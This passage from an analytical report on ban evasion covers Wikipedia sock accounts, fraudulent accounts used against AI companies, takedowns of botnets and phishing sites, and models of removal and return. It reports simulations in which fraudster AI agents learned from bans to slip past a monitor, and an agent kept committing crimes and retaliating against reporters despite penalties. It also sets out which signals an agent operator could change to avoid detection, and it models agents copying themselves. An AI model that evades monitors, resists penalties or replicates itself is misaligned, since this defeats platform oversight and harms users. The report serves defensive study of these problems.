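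The most active Wikipedia editors were less likely to leave during a block but more likely to reoffend. Busy editors have more chances to break a rule, so the study compared each reoffender with a reformed editor who had gone on to do at least as much on the site. Reoffenders had still written and received more comments before the block, and the comments they received came from a narrower circle of people, which may reflect long-running quarrels. But these patterns didn't predict individual behaviour well. A model that combined them with the editor's time on the site correctly predicted whether an editor would reoffend within six months 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

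Editors blocked for more than a day reoffended about as often as those with shorter blocks, but more of them left within a month (30% compared with 24%). Moderators presumably give longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide some deterrent effect.

Whether editors thought their block was fair seems to matter more. Blocked editors can still argue their case on their own talk pages. Those who apologised there were less likely to reoffend, while those who challenged the moderators with pointed questions were more likely to. Moderators shortened the blocks of about 15% of editors, and these editors reoffended much less, even though the typical reduction was only 22 hours.

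Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that a successful appeal makes the system seem fair, though they stress that they found only correlations. A simpler explanation is that moderators may be good at judging who won't reoffend. They usually shorten a block because the editor has convinced them it won't happen again.

The study followed accounts, not people. An editor who abandoned a blocked account and opened another would count as having left.

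### Matching banned accounts with their successors

Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied people who opened another account after a ban. The study started with 19,395 groups of accounts, each of which Wikipedia's moderators had traced to a single person or organisation by March 2021. Merging the groups that shared accounts left 18,707.

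Within each group, the researchers paired banned accounts with their successors. A successor was the first account opened after a ban, with no other ban in between. If moderators banned account A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and the same person opened C on Wednesday and D on Thursday, only B and C would form a pair. This rule produced 32,661 pairs. To stop the most persistent evaders from dominating the results, the researchers kept only the first pair from each group, which left 8,551.

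They compared the evaders with about 55,000 banned users who had no known successor account. Before the ban, the typical evader had been active for 18 days and had made 15 edits across seven pages, compared with four hours and three edits to one page for the typical non-evader. Evaders also swore less and chose offensive usernames less often. The people who came back were therefore more committed than other banned users and less obvious about breaking the rules.

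Part of this difference may come from how moderators catch evaders. An account with three edits gives them little to compare with a later account, so some supposed non-evaders may have returned unrecognised.

Half of the successor accounts appeared within five days of the ban. They typically lasted three and a half days, much less time than the accounts they replaced, but about 32% outlasted the original. These longer-lived successors swore less than the original accounts and had usernames that differed more from the old ones. But they returned to the same pages slightly more often than the successors that moderators caught sooner, so their owners seem to have kept the same editing interests.

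Shared pages were also a strong sign of a match. In real pairs, both accounts had edited an average of 12% of the pages that either had edited. In false pairs, which matched a banned account with an unrelated rule-breaker, the overlap was 0.01%. Username similarity differed far less between real and false pairs.

The researchers then trained simple statistical models for three tasks. They left usernames out, because evaders can change them so easily.

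The first model predicted, at the time of a ban, whether the user would come back. Its AUC was 0.78, meaning it had a 78% chance of rating a randomly chosen user who came back as more likely to return than a randomly chosen user who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Most of the predictive power came from how much the user had edited, and the user's language added little.

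After a new account had made only three edits, the second model compared it with a banned account to predict whether the same person was behind both. It distinguished evaders from ordinary, well-behaved newcomers with an AUC of 0.85. That is useful for deciding which accounts to check, but newcomers so outnumber evaders that many flagged accounts would still be innocent.

The third task began when somebody reported an account for breaking the rules. One model predicted whether the account belonged to an evader, with an AUC of 0.90. Another took a known successor and ranked up to 50 recently banned accounts by how likely each was to be the original. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.97. This metric is the average score across cases, where the model gets one point for ranking the right account first, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. A model that ranked the right account first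 in 94 cases out of 100 and second in the other six would score 0.97.

This last score understates how hard the problem is. The model ranked a short list that always included the right account, whereas Wikipedia's records contain more than a million banned accounts. It would still rank a banned account first for a newcomer who had never had one. Niverthi and colleagues advise moderators not to penalise anyone on suspicion alone and to use such tools only alongside human judgement.

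### The returners missing from the data

The 8,551 pairs leave out evaders whom moderators never caught. Moderators may well have linked many of the known pairs because both accounts edited the same pages. If so, the models partly learned to repeat what moderators already do. The models' scores are weak evidence of how well they would detect evaders who changed their subject as well as their account.

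The other is the person who came back and behaved. The study included only successors that moderators later banned too, so it can't show what share of banned people return, or what share of those who return cause trouble again. A well-behaved returner may even be a success for a platform that cares more about harm than punishment.

Reddit said in a 2020 post, cited by Niverthi and colleagues, that moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. These volunteers can't see network addresses, so they rely on what people write and when. The true share may be lower, since Reddit can count only the evaders that someone has recognised.

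The 10% figure predates Reddit's newer enforcement measures. By 2024, Reddit offered moderators a filter that holds back posts from suspected evaders, and its own research found that moderators ranked stopping evaders and spammers as their greatest need. In 2026 the company began using language models to check accounts for suspicious behaviour from the moment they are opened, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. It may also require proof that a human runs an account that appears automated.

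### Replacement accounts at AI companies

AI companies have the same problem with their customers, even though they often know more about them than a forum moderator does. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because it saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the company found her second account only after the police released her name. OpenAI's system for stopping banned users from opening new accounts had failed to stop her.

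Organised groups can replace accounts on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Developers often legitimately distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these companies to distil Claude.

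According to Anthropic, the companies bought access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Across the three campaigns, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so many may have looked unremarkable on their own.

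Anthropic connected the accounts by looking at many of them together. Some shared payment methods or sent requests with coordinated timing. Anthropic also used network addresses, technical details of the requests, and tips from other companies that had seen the same customers. Another clue was that variations of the same narrow request arrived tens of thousands of times. In Moonshot's case, details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

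The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. After Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The quick switch suggests somebody was directing the accounts centrally, and banning any one of them would hardly have affected that person's plans.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and it published its conclusions without the account records behind them. The case is good evidence that organised customers replace accounts in large numbers, but it can't be used to calculate how often banned customers return, because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it had banned or how quickly replacements appeared.

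### Bans and penalties in simulated groups of agents

The evaders on Wikipedia and the customers of AI companies were people. Two experiments have tested how AI agents respond when a platform bans or penalises some of them, but neither let a banned agent return.

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all AI agents. The fraudsters posted bogus offers, contacted users privately and tried to get them to transfer money. A separate model monitored public activity, gave each account a risk score and banned those above a threshold. When the fraudsters ran on the model DeepSeek-V3, the bans cut the share of users who lost money from 15% to 3%, and the monitor banned no innocent users.

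The researchers then ran five rounds of bans, each removing 20% of the fraudsters. After every round, the remaining fraudsters received a record of what the banned ones had done in public and adjusted their behaviour. The monitor still banned no innocent users, but the share of fraudsters it detected fell from about 90% to about 75%.

This is only modest evidence that agents learn from bans. In a group of ten, one agent makes a difference of ten percentage points. The monitor caught 74.5% of the fraudsters in the main experiment, whose description doesn't mention any such learning, so the fall to 75% here may partly reflect differences between runs. This experiment tested whether accomplices learn from someone else's ban, which differs from ban evasion but is relevant to it, because an operator who keeps a banned agent's records could presumably give them to its replacement.

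*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested penalties instead of bans. Ten agents shared a simulated town where they could work, vote and talk, but also punch, intimidate or rob each other or set fire to buildings. All ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because Grok agents had been especially violent in an earlier simulation. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty.

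The penalties had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, which was also the time between an agent's actions. Of 57 penalties, 49 were followed by another crime from the same agent. Seven of the other eight came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left for another crime. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported someone.

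But this was almost entirely a test of one agent, Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 penalties and committed 86% of the crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than something to avoid.

The incentive to stop was also weak. By the researchers' rough calculation, an offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was at most about 70 points, less than the gain. An agent that carefully weighed gains against losses might therefore have carried on too. But making influence worthless in an earlier experiment did not clearly reduce crime, so Anchor's profile is probably the better explanation.

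The other nine agents may have responded to the risk of being caught. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record of every action made proof certain. But their instructions also included a statement that a reported crime would always be proven, and that statement alone could have caused the difference.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the simulation five times under each set of rules, for only two simulated days each time. With so few runs, they did not test for statistical significance. They found that crime stopped completely when the town's software refused harmful actions outright, although Anchor kept trying. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind that software, and all three designed the rules it applied, so they had an interest in the result. They tried to limit the influence of that interest by registering their plans in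 advance and publishing every run.

If Anchor's behaviour is typical of agents with harmful instructions, the length of a suspension will matter even less for them than it did for Wikipedia's editors. An agent that returns after a week with the same instructions will probably do the same thing again. Wikipedia's moderators look for a convincing apology before they shorten a block, but an agent can write one without changing in any other way. Before readmitting an agent, a site should instead ask the operator what has changed in the agent's instructions or permissions.

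### What an agent would carry over to a new account

People who return after a ban keep habits that are hard to change, but an operator can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions in minutes. Some of the signals that identify returning people will therefore be much less reliable for agents. The table gives a judgement about each signal, inferred from how agents work and from the cases above rather than tested.

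| Signal | After a change of model | After a change of instructions | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Probably changes | May change | Unrelated agents on the same model can write alike |
| Names | May change | Easily changes | Anyone can copy a name |
| Timing | Mostly survives | Changes if the schedule does | Many agents use the same default schedule |
| Task and targets | Survives | Survives unless the operator gives up the task | Innocent users may share the interest |
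| Contacts and saved notes | Survive if the operator keeps the files | Survive if the operator keeps the files | Visible only when the agent uses them |
| Payment | Survives | Survives | A reseller's customers may share a payment method |
| Machine and network address | Usually survive | Survive | Operators can move, and unrelated customers can share an address |

Of the signals used to recognise returners, writing style loses the most value when the accounts are run by agents. Niverthi and colleagues considered language a fairly robust signal because it takes effort for a person to write differently, but an operator can change an agent's style by switching its model or persona file. Two strangers' agents running on the same model may also write more alike than one operator's agents running on different models, so a site that relied on style could ban a stranger instead of the returner.

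Timing has a similar problem. The 30-minute check-ins that OpenClaw sets by default would continue after a change of model, but every operator who kept the default would share them. It is much stronger evidence when hundreds of accounts start and stop together, as some of the accounts in Anthropic's case did.

The task is probably the best sign of a returning agent that an ordinary website can see. On Wikipedia, even the evaders who lasted longest went back to their old pages. An agent that promotes a fraudulent shop has to keep mentioning the shop, whatever model writes the posts. A more specific task is stronger evidence of a return, because many people can have a legitimate interest in the same encyclopedia page, but few will independently promote the same obscure shop.

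Saved notes can also reveal a return. If a new account continues an unfinished conversation that only the banned agent had taken part in, the operator has probably given it the old files. A small site could notice this without special software if it kept the banned agent's messages.

Payment and machine records don't depend on the model or its instructions, so they should be the most useful for finding the operator. But a wiki has no payment records, and a cloud company may not know which posts caused the ban. Anthropic could connect accounts because it had payment details, network addresses and the content of requests in one place. Even then, a shared payment method could lead to a reseller with many unrelated customers.

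If an operator changes the model, the account and the task, a website may have no way to recognise the agent. That matters less if the new task is harmless, since the behaviour that led to the ban has stopped. If the new task is harmful too, the site can still ban the agent for the new behaviour, but will treat it as a first offence.

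## What takedowns of botnets, phishing sites and attack services have achieved

Criminals' software is in some ways a closer parallel to AI agents than Reddit's users are, because it keeps running until someone removes the machine it runs on, the address it uses or the channel that gives it orders, whereas a banned person has to decide to come back. Researchers have about twenty years of evidence on attempts to stop such software.

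A botnet is a network of computers controlled by whoever infected them with malware. A phishing site is a fake website, often imitating a bank's, that collects visitors' passwords. A DDoS-for-hire service sells distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that after police seized dozens of attack services in December 2022, some customers' programs kept sending them orders for months. One customer, probably a reseller, caused most of a six-week surge of about 500 sessions a day. The orders had no effect because the addresses now led to a page about the seizure, but the customer apparently hadn't noticed. An AI agent with an inattentive operator could keep trying a closed account in the same way.

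In the cases below, people did most of the rebuilding after a takedown. A capable agent might do some of that work itself, so agents could return faster than these criminals did.

### How long phishing sites survive

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, checked reported phishing sites twice an hour to see when they disappeared. The 1,695 ordinary sites in their sample lasted an average of 62 hours after the first report, but the median was 20 hours. Of these sites, 28% lasted more than two days, and one lasted over 17 weeks.

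A few long-lived sites can raise the mean lifetime far above the median. If nine sites last 10 hours each and a tenth lasts 1,000 hours, the median is 10 hours and the mean is 109, and the tenth site accounts for 92% of the total time online. Moore and Clayton's data were similarly skewed. They fitted a lognormal distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. Under that distribution, the 28% of phishing sites that last more than two days account for about 80% of the hours that all phishing sites spend online.

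Those hours matter because victims keep arriving. Moore and Clayton estimated from the visitor records of a small number of sites that a site caught about 18 victims if it was removed within a day, and about eight more for each further day. One fake PayPal page, hidden on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority, received responses steadily for a month and a half. A company that removed most sites within an hour and forgot the rest could report an excellent median removal time while most of the harm continued.

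Banks often hire specialist firms to get phishing sites removed, but some sites lasted because the responsible firm didn't know about them. CircleID (2008) reports a later finding by Moore and Clayton that these sites stayed up about five days longer than sites the firm knew about. The firms refused to share their lists of phishing sites with each other, according to Light Blue Touchpaper (2009), a blog by security researchers at Cambridge.

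Other sites lasted because they kept working when one part was removed. One gang, which accounted for about half of all reports in 2007, spread its sites over a pool of domain names and hijacked machines. Its domains lasted 95 hours on average. When internet providers removed machines, the gang added new ones at a rate that closely matched the removals (a correlation of 0.74). But daily removals of machines and domains were almost unrelated (0.14), which suggests that the providers and the domain registrars weren't coordinating. An operator of AI agents would have the same advantage if it lost its machines to a cloud company's shutdown one week and its accounts to a platform's ban the next.

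Phishing sites now disappear sooner, but a minority still last for weeks. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses and found a median life of 5.5 hours after detection and a mean of 54 hours. The median was almost three-quarters lower than in 2007, but the mean was only about an eighth lower. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sources and counted sites differently. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if defenders had become much faster with easy cases and hardly any faster with difficult ones.

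Some sites disappeared without being taken down. Pages imitating the US Postal Service had a median life of under two hours, perhaps because the criminals ran short campaigns and then left. About 3% of all sites came back after failing three checks in a row. The true share may be higher, because Lee and colleagues designed their software to stop checking a site at that point.

These lifetimes also leave out the time before anyone detected the site. *Sunrise to Sunset* found that the average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and that detection came nine hours after the first. Even if sites had been removed as soon as they were detected, the average attack would already have run for over 40% of that time. Detection was also slow in the AI incidents of July 2026, where it accounted for most of the delay.

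Other recent measurements range from an hour to several months, partly because they count different things. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) gives a median life of 118 days for domains used in text-message scams, which it attributes partly to scammers re-registering the same names. A domain can stay registered after its fraudulent page is gone, so these figures may be a better measure of how long names stay registered than of how long people are in danger.

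Reporting a site doesn't always speed up its removal. *INFERMAL* (2025) reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. Those domains lasted 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains it hadn't reported. The complaints may have added nothing because the registrars were already getting the same warnings from elsewhere.

Complaints about less familiar scams had more mixed results. *ReDence* (2026) found 4,042 scam websites, many of which browser warnings didn't cover, and reported them to 71 hosting companies. During the observation period, 27 companies never replied and 18 only acknowledged the report. The other 26 confirmed removing 583 sites, about 14% of those reported, though some of the companies that never replied may have removed sites too. Reports of misbehaving AI agents would probably have similarly mixed results, because few hosting companies have an established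 process for handling them.

Removal can also leave the original weakness in place. The security company F-Secure cites another study by Moore and Clayton, in which criminals again broke into 20% of hacked phishing hosts within six months. Likewise, deleting an agent's posts won't keep it out if it still has a stolen credential.

### Police action against attack services

Attack services have to be easy for customers to find, so they are also easy for police to find. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 of them. One was back within three days, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). Its replacement domain dated from June, six months before the seizure, and customers' old logins still worked, so the service had apparently kept its customer records.

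A larger operation began on 14 December 2022. The FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest services, about half of those then operating. Police also arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. A second wave followed in May 2023. Vu and colleagues measured the results of both waves. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the services beforehand, so they weren't entirely independent, but their findings were not favourable to the operation.

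| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, including nine from the first wave |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No significant effect |

The second wave looks worse partly because nine of the 11 services it targeted had already rebuilt once, so their owners were willing and able to do it again. The less committed owners had left after the first wave, when 23 services failed to return. Two of those owners advertised their domains and source code for sale or looked for freelance work, and the rest quietly disappeared.

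Vu and colleagues measured attacks in four ways, using two networks of decoy servers, alerts from a security company and the services' own published counts. All four showed a significant fall in at least some types of attack after the first wave of seizures. Weekly attacks recorded by one decoy network fell from about 45,000 to 25,000, while the services' own total fell from about 55 million to 45 million. But attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the sources had also shown a significant fall the year before, when there was no seizure. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

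The returning services lost most of their visitors. The seized domains had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues describe this as a loss of 80–90%, although these round figures imply slightly less. Yet the number of attacks recovered within weeks, so visits to the seized services alone would have overstated the operation's lasting effect. Customers may have moved to new services or changed methods, and the two largest services, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves.

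Police have continued the takedowns anyway. The US Department of Justice reports more than 100 domains seized and more than 11 people charged over four years. In a 2026 operation, investigators also searched the servers behind the websites. Searching servers may achieve more than seizing another domain, because a service can buy a new domain in minutes but needs working servers to carry out attacks.

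The Cambridge researchers define success modestly. They would be satisfied if teenagers and gamers stopped casually using attack services and only committed criminals still used them. The aim, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), is that "the market never feels stable again".

### Malware networks that criminals rebuilt

Seizing more equipment doesn't guarantee a longer effect. In June 2026, an international police operation seized about 50 domains and nearly 200 servers from StealC and Amadey, two families of malicious software used to steal passwords (Poireault, 2026, *Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*). It also froze €41 million in cryptocurrency and recovered 27 million stolen credentials (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Opération Endgame*).

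By November, StealC's operators had rebuilt their network, and European police dismantled more than 100 of its servers. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) reports that this second action involved no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures. The first action had kept StealC down for less than five months, and possibly much less, since the rebuilt network must have been running for some time before the second. The Emotet botnet, which police disrupted in January 2021, stayed away for about ten months.

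The June operation may still have helped, since rebuilding takes time and money. The rebuilt network depended on a new supplier. German investigators traced it to Virtualine, a hosting company of the kind that ignores complaints. The FBI had seized Virtualine in October. One such host can serve many criminals, so seizing it can disrupt several networks at once.

Police can also clean up the infected machines. In November 2026, American authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized its domains, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026). Gootloader has been linked to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. If police seize only the domains, the malware stays on the servers, and its operators may find a way to reach it again. It is too early to know how long the effect of this clean-up will last.

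Cleaning every infected machine is often impossible. Vu and colleagues cite Conficker, one of the largest botnets. Defenders took over the addresses that its machines contacted for orders, but millions of machines were still infected years later. A machine that can't receive orders is much less dangerous, so counting infections understates what the takeover achieved. But defenders have to keep control of those addresses for as long as the infected machines exist.

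### The attempt to force Kiwi Farms offline

Private companies can also act together without a court order. In August 2022, a member of Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing people, falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a campaign to get internet companies to stop serving the forum. *No Easy Way Out* examines what happened next, using the forum's complete public archive of ten million posts.

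Cloudflare, which had protected the forum from denial-of-service attacks, dropped it on 3 September. A Russian competitor took over and withdrew two days later. Another protection company and a domain provider then dropped the forum, and eventually several of the largest carriers of internet traffic blocked it. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September and again from 23 to 29 October.

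The forum's owner kept finding or building replacements for the services that companies withdrew, and eventually hosted the forum through his own company. Visitors moved from one of its domains to the next, and some discussion moved to Telegram until the forum came back. The campaigners lost interest within weeks.

By the end of 2022, the forum's activity and traffic were about half their earlier levels. About 87% of casual members had left, but half of the most active ones stayed and posted nearly as often as before. The publicity also brought in almost 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were unusually hostile for the first two weeks. *No Easy Way Out* has no data on harassment outside the forum, so it can't show whether the victims were any safer.

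In 2017, the owner took the forum down himself for 19 days because people were harassing his family, which was longer than the two outages of autumn 2022 combined. Although a dozen companies could each remove something the forum needed, only the owner could decide to stop replacing what they removed.

### Why some disruptions last longer, and whether agents are similar

Arresting or otherwise stopping the person in charge seems to matter most when nobody else would take over. The arrests of December 2022 removed a few sellers from a market with many others who could serve their customers. Kiwi Farms, by contrast, depended heavily on one determined owner. *No Easy Way Out* concludes that orders against individual service providers are unlikely to work unless someone also stops or deters the people who maintain the site. None of this research isolates the effect of an arrest, because police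 usually seize equipment at the same time.

An agent's operator is often more like the forum's owner than like one of dozens of sellers. If a fraudster goes to prison, a stranger is unlikely to take over the fraudster's agents. But the agents won't stop just because their operator is gone, so police would also need to seize or suspend the machines they run on.

A model provider can stop AI agents in much the same way that defenders stop a botnet by taking over the channel that delivers its orders. An infected computer waits for instructions from an address, and an agent on a hosted model needs a reply from the provider before it can take its next step. If the provider closes the customer's account, the agents stop but their software remains in place, as Conficker's did. This doesn't work when the operator runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, because the agents don't need replies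 from a provider.

The evidence for repeated action is weaker. A second round of seizures had little effect on the attack services, and StealC's operators rebuilt after losing hundreds of servers. Repeated action can still discourage operators. After the first wave, the operator of one attack service wrote that the business was risky and unsustainable because more police action was coming. The people who run AI agents can also get tired and worry about prison, even though the agents don't. But they will persist longer if an agent can replace a lost account in seconds than if they have to spend an evening doing it themselves. Repeated removal is therefore more promising against things that agents can't easily replace, such as a verified customer account with a cloud company.

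Police have also tried to make customers distrust the services. Before the first wave, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake attack services that warned anyone who registered. The fakes drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded within about a week of its peak. The agency had earlier bought search advertisements warning that such attacks were illegal. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped.

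This approach could work against people who sell agents or access to models. The resellers that Anthropic accused of running thousands of fraudulent accounts have customers who expect a reliable service, and frequent bans would make it less reliable. Customers might also stay away if they thought a reseller could be passing their names to the authorities. The approach would not work against operators who run agents only for their own use, because they have no customers to scare off.

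## Measuring whether removals outpace returns

In December 2022, police seized 48 attack services, but attacks recovered within weeks. The number of takedowns reflected police effort well but was a poor measure of the remaining harm. Counting shutdowns of AI agents has the same problem, so anyone trying to stop a group of them needs to know how many are still active and whether new ones appear faster than old ones disappear.

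### The figures that platforms publish

Platforms publicise the number of removals more than any other figure. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. This number depends partly on what the company counts. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* gives a total of about 9.5 million videos for the last quarter of 2024, which excludes another 54.2 million that YouTube removed because it had closed the channels they were on.

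Removals also fall when a platform looks for fewer kinds of violations. Facebook's count of removed hateful posts fell to 3.4 million, its lowest since 2018, after Meta stopped proactively enforcing all but its most serious rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. That drop doesn't show that people were posting less hate.

Platforms also publish the share of removed items that they found before any user reported them. TikTok's share in Kenya was 99.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 800,000 Videos in Kenya for Platform Violations* (2026). This share leaves out violations that neither the platform nor its users found. If software finds 990 bad accounts and users report another 10, the share is 99%, even if 1,000 more remain active and unnoticed. The share also rises if users stop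 reporting. Facebook's share for fake accounts was 99.9% in late 2025, yet Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active users.

That 5% is an example of prevalence, the share of all activity, views or accounts that breaks the rules. Platforms usually estimate prevalence from a random sample, so the estimate can include violations that their detectors missed. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate, and estimates it by having reviewers check a sample of viewed videos for violations. In late 2020 the rate was 0.16–0.18% of views, according to YouTube (2021).

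Prevalence can change even if users behave as before. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because the company had tightened its rules on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity seemed to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Other changes are real, such as the increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events.

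Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. This would allow larger samples, but if the models checking the samples are similar to the ones removing posts, they may miss the same posts, and prevalence will look lower than it is.

YouTube's rate has a more basic limitation for AI agents because Google excludes spam from it, even though spam and scams accounted for 87% of the channels YouTube closed in the last quarter of 2024. The rate also gives little weight to harm that few people see, because it is based on views. A fraudulent message to one pensioner has a single view, and an agent that copies a private database may have none.

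Figures on removal speed depend on when timing begins. TikTok removed 96.3% of the Kenyan videos within 24 hours of posting, and 86.5% of those in Nepal in the same quarter, according to B360's *TikTok releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026). Videos removed late can matter more than their share suggests. About 80% of the videos YouTube removed in late 2024 had ten views or fewer, while 1.3% had more than 10,000. That 1.3% must have had at least 1.2 billion views in total, at least 50 times as many as the 80% could have had.

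A platform also needs to know how often it removes the wrong things. Meta puts its precision for the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one Facebook removal in 11 was a mistake. It had earlier described its mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content, and both figures can be right. If Facebook removes 5,000 of a million posts and 450 of those removals are wrong, the mistakes are 9% of removals but only 0.045% of posts. Appeals can't replace measuring precision, because they cover only the decisions that people contest.

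### Why removal counts mislead

Suppose 200 misbehaving accounts arrive on a platform every day, and each lasts five days on average before the platform removes it. By Little's law, the number active at any time equals daily arrivals multiplied by average lifetime, or about 1,000. If the platform then finds accounts twice as fast, each lasts two and a half days on average and only about 500 are active. Removals rise while the platform clears the backlog, then return to 200 a day, because the platform can't keep removing more accounts than arrive.

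| Situation | Arrivals per day | Average lifetime | Active accounts | Removals per day, once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 5 days | 1,000 | 200 |
| Faster removal | 200 | 2.5 days | 500 | 200 |
| Slower removal | 200 | 10 days | 2,000 | 200 |
| Half of sign-ups blocked | 100 | 5 days | 500 | 100 |
| Faster removal, but operators open twice as many accounts | 400 | 2.5 days | 1,000 | 400 |

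The platform removes 200 accounts a day whether 500 or 2,000 are active. Blocking half of the sign-ups reduces the number of active accounts as much as faster removal does, but it also halves the removal count, so the platform appears to be doing less. If operators respond to faster removal by opening twice as many accounts, removals double and the number of active accounts returns to its starting level.

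The calculation assumes that accounts arrive at a steady rate and disappear only when the platform removes them, but real arrivals come in waves. Facebook acted on 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of almost 60%. Over the same period, Meta's estimate of the fake share rose from about 4% to 5%. Meta rounds these estimates, so the true increase may have been small, but nothing suggests that the extra removals reduced the number of active fakes. Most likely, more fake accounts arrived. Meta expects the number it acts on to vary with how many its adversaries create.

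### Returning and copying

Some arrivals replace accounts the platform has already removed. Suppose that after each removal, the person behind the account opens one new account with probability *p*. Each person then has a first account, a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The average number of accounts per person is therefore 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*).

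If *p*, the chance that a person returns after a removal, is 0.9, each person uses 10 accounts on average. Lowering *p* to 0.8 cuts that to five, so the platform makes five fewer removals per person. Lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the average only from 2 to about 1.7. Making returns slightly harder therefore helps most when nearly everyone returns.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to return, and just as likely after the tenth ban as after the first. But bans tend to put off the less committed, as the seizures of attack services did, so those who remain are more likely to return. The formula's estimate of accounts per person can therefore be far too low. Suppose half of the people never return and the other half return with probability 0.9 after each ban. Then 45% return after their first ban, and the formula gives about 1.8 accounts per person. The true average is 5.5,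 because the persistent half use an average of 10 each.

The formula also stops working if each removal leads to one or more new accounts on average, or if agents multiply independently of removals. For example, an operator might start more copies of a profitable agent, or the agent might be able to start copies itself. With such copying, the population grows at the copying rate minus the removal rate.

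Suppose each active agent gives rise to new ones at a rate of 0.5 a day, and defenders remove agents at a rate of 0.4 a day per active agent. The population then grows continuously at a rate of 10% a day and doubles in ln 2 / 0.1 days, or about seven. If a sweep removes 90% of the agents at once, the remaining tenth has to multiply by 10 to undo it, which takes ln 10 / 0.1 days, or about 23. Defenders who repeated the sweep every 23 days would face about the same number of agents each time.

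A modest improvement in everyday removal would do more than the sweep. At a removal rate of 0.4 a day, an agent lasts two and a half days on average. If the defenders cut this to less than two days, removals would outpace copying and the population would shrink. At a removal rate of 0.6 a day, the population would halve about every seven days.

These rates apply only if the defenders can remove the same proportion of agents however many there are. A team that has to review each case may instead have a fixed daily limit, and would then fall further behind the longer it waited. If the limit is 400 removals a day and each agent makes an average of 0.5 copies a day, 1,000 agents increase by about 100 a day, but 2,000 increase by about 600.

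The model also assumes that copying never slows down, although every copy needs computing power that someone has to pay for. It treats all agents as equally easy to find. When only a handful are left, chance affects the outcome more than averages do. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real agents, and they mainly show which quantities a defender would have to measure.

### Estimating the agents that nobody found

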